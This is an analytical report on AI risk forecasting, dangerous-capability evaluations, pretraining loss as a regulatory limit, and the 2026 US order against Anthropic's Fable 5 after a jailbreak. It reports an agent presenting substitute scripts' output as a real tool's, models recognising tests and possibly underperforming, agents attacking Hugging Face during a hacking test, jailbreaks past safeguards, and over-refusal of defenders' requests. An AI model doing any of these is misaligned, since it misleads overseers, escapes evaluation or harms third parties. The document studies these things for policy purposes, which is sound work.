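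The choice of questions also introduces bias. Researchers build tests that current models fail, and companies then train their models to pass them, so forecasters should expect scores on a prominent new test to rise quickly. A dangerous ability that no company is trying to improve may not grow as quickly. Questions with clear answers within a few years also get scored first, which leaves out slow harms and most disagreements about catastrophe.

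Complete lists of predictions make it harder to quote only the successes or only the failures. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next year and publicly grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its authors both choose and grade the predictions, so the score is little evidence of how accurate forecasts on harder questions would be.

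In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not help identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

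## How well a capability can be verified before it does harm

People who distrust forecasts can ask governments to wait for a demonstration before regulating, but this works only if someone can demonstrate a dangerous capability before it does harm. Developers mostly look for such capabilities by running capability evaluations.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start with an idea of how a model could hurt people, then choose safer tasks that stand in for the harmful act and try to get the model to do them. Good performance is a warning sign, and the developer responds with some agreed action, such as holding back the release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add in *Declare and Justify* that developers who want to anticipate future models test for precursors, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one.

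Anthropic ran a biology test on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The group without Claude scored 25% and the group with it scored 63%, which Anthropic counted as a 2.53-fold improvement, or *uplift*. *Primers • Claude 4*, a third-party guide, reports that Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest uplift it would accept without stronger protections.

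Each score had a margin of 13 percentage points. If one score was too high by that much and the other too low, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Groups this small could not show whether the model's uplift was above or below 2.8.

OpenAI's hacking tests that July used a *cyber range*, an imitation computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range copied the network of a small online shop, with sensitive data in cloud storage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the results for ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI ran the shop scenario thirty times in each of three settings:

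- with only the goal and a key to the first machine
- with a rough plan as well
- with part of the attack code

No model got the data in the first two settings. When given part of the code, ChatGPT agent and two older models succeeded in most attempts. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent's hacking ability below "High".

### Why a failed test proves little

A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail thirty times in a row about 4% of the time. Thirty failures are therefore weak evidence against a success rate somewhat below 10%, and a criminal who can attack hundreds of shops doesn't need better odds. OpenAI partly allows for this by scoring whether a model solves a task at least once in twelve attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would do so 72% of the time.

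Evaluators may also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could raise them. It tried several such methods, including testing a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. AISI found that even modest computing limits made models look weaker at hacking.

Ordinary faults can lower a score too. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning, without its usual searches and code. Its scores on two sets of biology questions fell below o3's. On another task, the agent could not install a protein-design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. Someone who saw only the scores could not have known whether the model was weak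 or the test had gone wrong.

An accurate test result can go out of date after a model is released, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a company can add search or other tools to a model months after testing it. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 at biology tasks that did not benefit much from searching, but on ten questions that required finding particular publications, it answered four correctly while o3 averaged 1.5.

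Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic discussed this awareness in its February 2026 system card. The awareness is a particular problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, since the model may be careful only during the test. It can also spoil a test of ability if the model deliberately does badly.

### Why a passed test may also prove little

A model with web access may find the answers to a test online. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures. The median score among 19 PhD scientists was 42%. After OpenAI removed more leaked answers, o3's score fell, and every model in the comparison scored below the median scientist. A rule that took effect when a model beat the median scientist would have applied to o3 because of the leak.

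Success on computer-based tasks also differs from success in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports Active Site's laboratory trial, found no such benefit on the core tasks. The margin of error was wide, and people with AI might have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish those tasks as people without it. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 80% of those who completed the study with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it.

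Tests with novices can miss the people AI helps most. Seven biosecurity experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

Marginal risk depends on what the comparison group can use. In the computer-based study, AI gave novices no advantage on one set of virology questions. Those without it scored 0.58 and those with it scored 0.53. Both groups had received the main paper on the method, and the researchers suspect that this changed the task from finding the literature to interpreting one paper. If they are right, a comparison with basic web searches alone could overstate how much a model helps people who already know what to read.

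Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in capability. If every new model makes people 20% more capable than the last, no single release looks alarming, but five releases multiply their ability by about 2.5. California's SB 53 avoids this by comparing a model with sources other than foundation models.

A large uplift in a test would not raise the danger by the same factor. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

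Suppose there is a 20% chance that the invented model Larch could help an amateur make a pathogen. A test catches 70% of models with that ability and wrongly flags 30% of those without it. If the test flags Larch, the chance rises to about 37%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 10%, which is still above the 8% at which the early rule in the $500 billion example paid for itself when officials moved quickly. Either result is useful evidence, but neither settles the question.

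### The assumptions behind a test

Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list ten assumptions that must hold before a developer can use evaluations to argue that its models are safe. The first three concern existing models and the other seven future ones. Barnett and Thiergart separate misuse by people from harm that a model causes by acting on its own.

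| Assumption | Whether developers could justify it, in their view |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for a model acting alone |
| A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous ones | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for a model acting alone |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for a model acting alone |
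| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for a model acting alone |
| The test tasks measure the precursor skills well | Much the same as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not at present |
| Evaluators have fully brought out the precursor skills | Much the same as for existing models |
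| The gap in training compute between precursor and danger is big enough to notice | No |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not without a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

Two later events support their doubts. Anthropic gave up its fixed sixfold compute margin because it could not predict how a larger model would perform. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, so the evaluation itself became a way for a model to cause harm.

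To show that a model is safe, a regulator needs a test that every dangerous model would pass, so that failing it rules out the danger. Simple biology questions may be enough for this. To justify a ban, the regulator needs a test that only dangerous models would pass, and that test must be close to the real task.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions for outside experts to review. They suggest that regulation could halt development if the justifications were inadequate, and for high-risk systems they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. Since they think developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions, a strict regulator would have to stop much of frontier development. The publication requirement would be useful even without the halt, because officials could see which test results to distrust. Casper and colleagues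 support process rules of this kind.

### Acting when nobody can rule a danger out

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below a danger threshold. This applied to Claude Opus 4, whose score in the weapons-planning test was close to the limit. Some outside testers also said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, so the company's tests were still running when it released Opus 4. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, was not near the threshold.

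Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better than earlier models on some weapons-related tasks. It therefore built them on the basis of forecasts, and began using them when a test of Opus 4 was inconclusive. It kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High". But its earlier models had already been close to that threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI later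 gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

Active Site's trial, which used AI models from the summer of 2025, suggests that few amateurs could have made a virus with their help, so the precautions companies took that year may have been early. But the results came out in February 2026, about ten months after o3 outscored most virologists, and the companies had to decide what to do in the meantime. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for help with known weapons, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes. By then Anthropic had been using its safeguards for nearly a year.

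The same notes report that Mythos did so well on many of the tests that the tests no longer showed how dangerous it was. Anthropic now relies more on an overall judgement of risk than on whether a model passes a fixed threshold. Outsiders will find that judgement harder to check than a score.

When nobody can rule out a danger, it is reasonable to add a filter that imposes little burden and can be removed. Banning a model on the same grounds is much harder to defend, because nobody can prove that a strong model lacks a dangerous ability. Waiting for a demonstration doesn't avoid disputes either, as the contested demonstration against Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 shows.

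### Pretraining loss as an earlier signal

Most of these tests need a model that can already answer questions or use tools. A developer can measure pretraining loss sooner, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or *token*. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

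A lower number means better prediction. This quantity is also called log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, these models typically assigned probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% to the correct next token.

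Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a pretraining loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one.

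Loss has some advantages for a regulator. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computing, so it would have registered gains that a compute threshold misses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Using it also doesn't require guessing which dangerous ability will come next. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware of evaluations, which should matter less for loss because it measures how well a raw model predicts text.

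Loss doesn't measure most of the capability that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan showed this in December by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
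| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum, so it is more useful for detecting danger than for showing that a model is safe. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

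凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes two other objections from Kaplan. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

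Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat such a limit. It could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model's loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to a token that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under a limit without using them, then leap ahead if the limit ended. They still think a limit would do more good than harm, provided that a reasonable third party administered it and that governments or companies could add other limits later.

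Losses per token are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit because the company uses many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text would solve most of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

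Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but would track three other things alongside them:

- general ability after all training is complete
- how well a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan would combine these measures with Amodei's proposed waiting period.

His plan covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss alone would miss, but it brings back the problems of elicitation and test recognition, especially in measuring whether a model can evade monitoring. Its general ability score is also measured later, when the model already exists and could escape or be stolen. A regulator could use loss to decide when to start preparing safeguards and more demanding tests, and the later measures to decide what a company may do with the finished model. It would need access to the companies'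 records and unreleased models for both.

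## How quickly governments act once a capability appears

A measurement of a dangerous capability protects people only if somebody acts on it in time. In the $500 billion example, assuming faster officials raised the break-even probability for an early rule from 2% to 8%, so the case for waiting depends heavily on how fast governments are. The European Union took more than five years to propose and begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, and California took almost two to bring a frontier AI law into force. But in June 2026 the US government forced a model off the market three days after its release.

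### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by its use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | National governments add general-purpose AI to their version | 19 |
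| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for "foundation models" to its version | 25 |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text, including the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses begin | 79 |

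Negotiations took 31 of the 63 months before enforcement, and formal adoption took another 8. Lawmakers deliberately left the remaining 24 for companies and regulators to prepare. The rules for general-purpose models moved faster than the rest, with agreement about a year after ChatGPT appeared, because lawmakers could add them to a bill already under way.

The Commission proposed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses before the Act's other parts, but they will be the last to apply. Companies were due to start following them in August 2026, but the technical standards they needed were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the following May lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

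California was quicker, with a law in effect almost 23 months after the first bill was introduced. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it that July, after the experts Newsom had commissioned published the California report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 1047 would have started to apply in January 2025, so the veto delayed California's law by a year and led to a narrower one.

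Presidents can act faster than legislatures. Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it lasted less than fifteen months. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* says that rescinding the order also ended a scheme for collecting the results of companies' red-team tests, so officials who became alarmed in 2026 had fewer ways to learn about a model than their predecessors had planned.

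### What a delay costs in capability

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *T* months. By the time the law applies, the measure will have grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If capability doubles every six months, a law that takes 24 months will apply to models sixteen times as capable, by that measure, as the ones lawmakers had in mind. The table uses METR's two estimates of how often AI models' time horizon doubles, which are about every seven months since 2019 and every 4.3 months among models released since 2023.

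| Delay | Months | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 taking effect | 23 | 10-fold | 41-fold |
| ChatGPT's release to the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models | 32 | 24-fold | 174-fold |
| ChatGPT's release to EU enforcement of those duties | 44 | 78-fold | 1,200-fold |
| Fable 5's release to the American order against it | 0.1 | 1% | 2% |

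The California row roughly matches what happened. METR estimated the time horizon of the best models at under ten minutes in early 2024 and about five hours at the end of 2025, at least a thirtyfold increase.

These figures don't measure how much risk a delay adds, because a task thirty times as long isn't thirty times as dangerous. They matter most for a law that contains a fixed number. Delay weakens a law much less if it names the result it is meant to prevent and that result has not happened yet.

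Regulatory lag is measured from when a capability appears, which may be long after a bill is introduced. California's SB 53 was already in force in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model widely seen as a serious hacking threat. But SB 53 only required Anthropic to publish its plans and report on them. The first government action to restrict such a model, an order to one company, came about two months after the announcement.

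### Three days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers were supposed to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

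Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

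On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

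Technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the first talks reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let the company give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

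### What the jailbreak demonstrated

David Sacks gave the government's side on X the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks considered any bypass that let someone operate a "cyber weapon" serious.

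Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. By the end of the month, Anthropic had tested the claim more fully and found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

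Anthropic's first statement did not mention that exploit code, so the company's initial description was a little too mild. The later tests still support its main point. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask. But she got the report from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own evidence. Anthropic also says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

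By this evidence, the jailbreak's marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Officials maintained that Amazon's jailbreak was already dangerous, as Herrera and Nolan report, but the order is easier to defend as a precaution against a *universal* jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody disputes that the underlying model is dangerous, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Within days of Fable 5's release, somebody found a gap in the barrier that kept the public from those abilities. The administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could find gaps too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. On this argument, the capability and a small gap had been demonstrated,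 but a large gap was still a projection.

Anthropic said that testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. This is limited evidence that attackers won't find one. Suppose finding one takes 10,000 hours on average, with an equal chance of success in every hour. Testers would then have about a 90% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours, while a hundred attackers working full time would put in 10,000 hours within three weeks. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find one eventually, and says it relies on monitoring to catch whoever uses it.

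The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a government with real security concerns would have applied the same controls to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which the technique also worked. An administration official told Axios that other models fell below the level Mythos had set. That distinction makes sense if the concern was a universal jailbreak, because a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would help an attacker less, but not if the concern was the jailbreak Amazon had actually found.

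### Other reasons for the order

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also suspected a Chinese group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had added about fifty organisations to the list of foreign and domestic users that officials had approved.

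Politics may also have played a part. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection with the order. But Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

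The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. According to an article in Lawfare, an official said the administration had tried to get the company to delay. The article's writer thinks Anthropic was wrong to brush off the warning that officials passed on. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Officials could have argued with Anthropic for hours without showing it the evidence in writing, which is the company's complaint.

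### The legal basis

Export law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private "is informed" letter notifying it that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

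Lutnick relied on the 2018 statute on emerging technologies, which the department had never used in this way, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that he used a rule about those countries to restrict people from everywhere, and notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

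Whether using a chatbot counts as an export is also disputed. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's country. Anthropic's engineers who handle the model's weights probably receive technology in this sense, but a customer only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the weights or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

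The government could reply that customers can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access may give away some of the technology. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer can be controlled technology if it contains the information needed to build something already under export control, such as certain hacking tools. This second argument would support blocking particular answers, but to justify a ban on all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

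Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework. After Bloomberg published the letter, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that it was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic withdrew its models in response to an order that did not require it to. The company had little incentive to test this, because it risked criminal penalties and had a pending application to sell shares to the public. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

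### No review by other agencies

The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but no such review took place before the order against Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter didn't require one. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that CAISI was responsible for such evaluations.

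Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already asked Lutnick, in a letter of 18 June, whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging-technology statute (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked who had tested the models, whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. If Kessler is right, the department could use a private letter to avoid the procedure that Congress attached to controls on emerging technologies. Three departments could have reviewed the one report in the eighteen days before the controls ended.

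Members of Congress from both parties raised concerns about the order. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) quotes Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who thought the administration was right to treat hacking ability as a security issue but worried about harm to American companies and network defenders. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that political appointees were making decisions that experts should make.

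Outside Congress, more than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This went further than Anthropic, which says no other model is as effective as Mythos 5. Some people thought the company had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a firm that calls its product a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that agrees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

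### What it means for Ball's prediction

Ball argued in 2024 that governments would not stay indifferent to evidence of catastrophic capabilities, and the June order supports his argument. An administration that had come to office promising to remove restrictions on AI imposed the strictest one yet within a day of Jassy's call and about two months after Mythos Preview appeared. Ball thought that people who favoured early rules had to assume 6 to 18 months of government inaction, which is much longer than this.

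Ball had hoped that evidence would lead to a better law, but it led to a letter with no published standard. Kahn quotes him calling the order "simply cartoonish". Ball couldn't understand why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would also stop Britain from using the best American models.

The order took effect quickly partly because of how Anthropic distributes its models. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could shut off access in an evening. If Anthropic had published the weights, Lutnick's letter would have come three days too late to recover them. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the whole demonstration, comes from a Chinese company beyond the reach of an American export order. In the break-even formula, fast government action raises *r*, the share of the loss that late action averts, for closed models but hardly changes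 it for open ones.

Governments have been slower to act on other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the response was slower than the one to a phone call from the head of a large company. In December, the European Commission was reportedly still preparing to open formal investigations. On 4 August, five senators wrote to the administration about the attack. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, includes the text of their letter. They supported intervention in principle, but asked for a law with public standards, a chance for companies to rebut the evidence, and criteria for lifting restrictions.

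### Speed without a standard

Nobody could tell Anthropic what would count as a fix. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with current methods. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

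Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also lists commitments by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls without saying when he would do so, and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The terms bind only Anthropic, so other developers can learn little from them.

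Kessler suggested in July that this uncertainty was useful. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with the voluntary testing framework, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". A vague threat does encourage cooperation, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order. But the threat also teaches companies to please officials, which may not make their models safer. A company that knew which test results would lead to an order could prepare for them.

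Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first point. A government could write a threshold on such a scale into a rule, but the rule would restrict the same companies that are drafting the scale.

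### Rules rushed after an alarm

Acting too quickly on an alarm also does harm. Fable 5 was unavailable for eighteen days, and the defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks. The order also shut out allied governments, many of which had used Mythos to search their own systems for flaws. Trump refused a British request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo. A week before the order, his administration had insisted in a memorandum that no supplier should be able to cut off AI that American forces depend on. According to the first Just Security article, the order made Anthropic cut off America's allies in the same way.

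Some of the order's harms continued after it ended. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 less useful to the people it was meant to serve. Strict safeguards can also hurt defenders. The senators wrote that Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. They also worried that customers who could lose access without notice would switch to Chinese models permanently.

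The order could still have been a reasonable gamble if the danger was large enough. For example, a shutdown that cost $1 billion would have been worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a $100 billion attack by one percentage point. The shutdown could only prevent attacks that needed Fable 5, since an attacker could still use the other models. Officials may have had secret evidence that such a reduction was likely, but they have not said so.

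Temporary orders are easier to correct than permanent laws. In May 1991 a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in the English city of Bradford, and by late July Parliament had passed the Dangerous Dogs Act. The Act banned a few types of dog, which officials identified by appearance as a proxy for danger. Courts had to order many dogs destroyed that had done nothing wrong, until Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997. In 2016 the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, counted 30 deaths from dog attacks since the Act, 21 of which involved types that were not banned. Legislators rushing to pass an AI law could choose an equally bad proxy, for example by restricting all models that find software flaws because one of them had helped an attacker.

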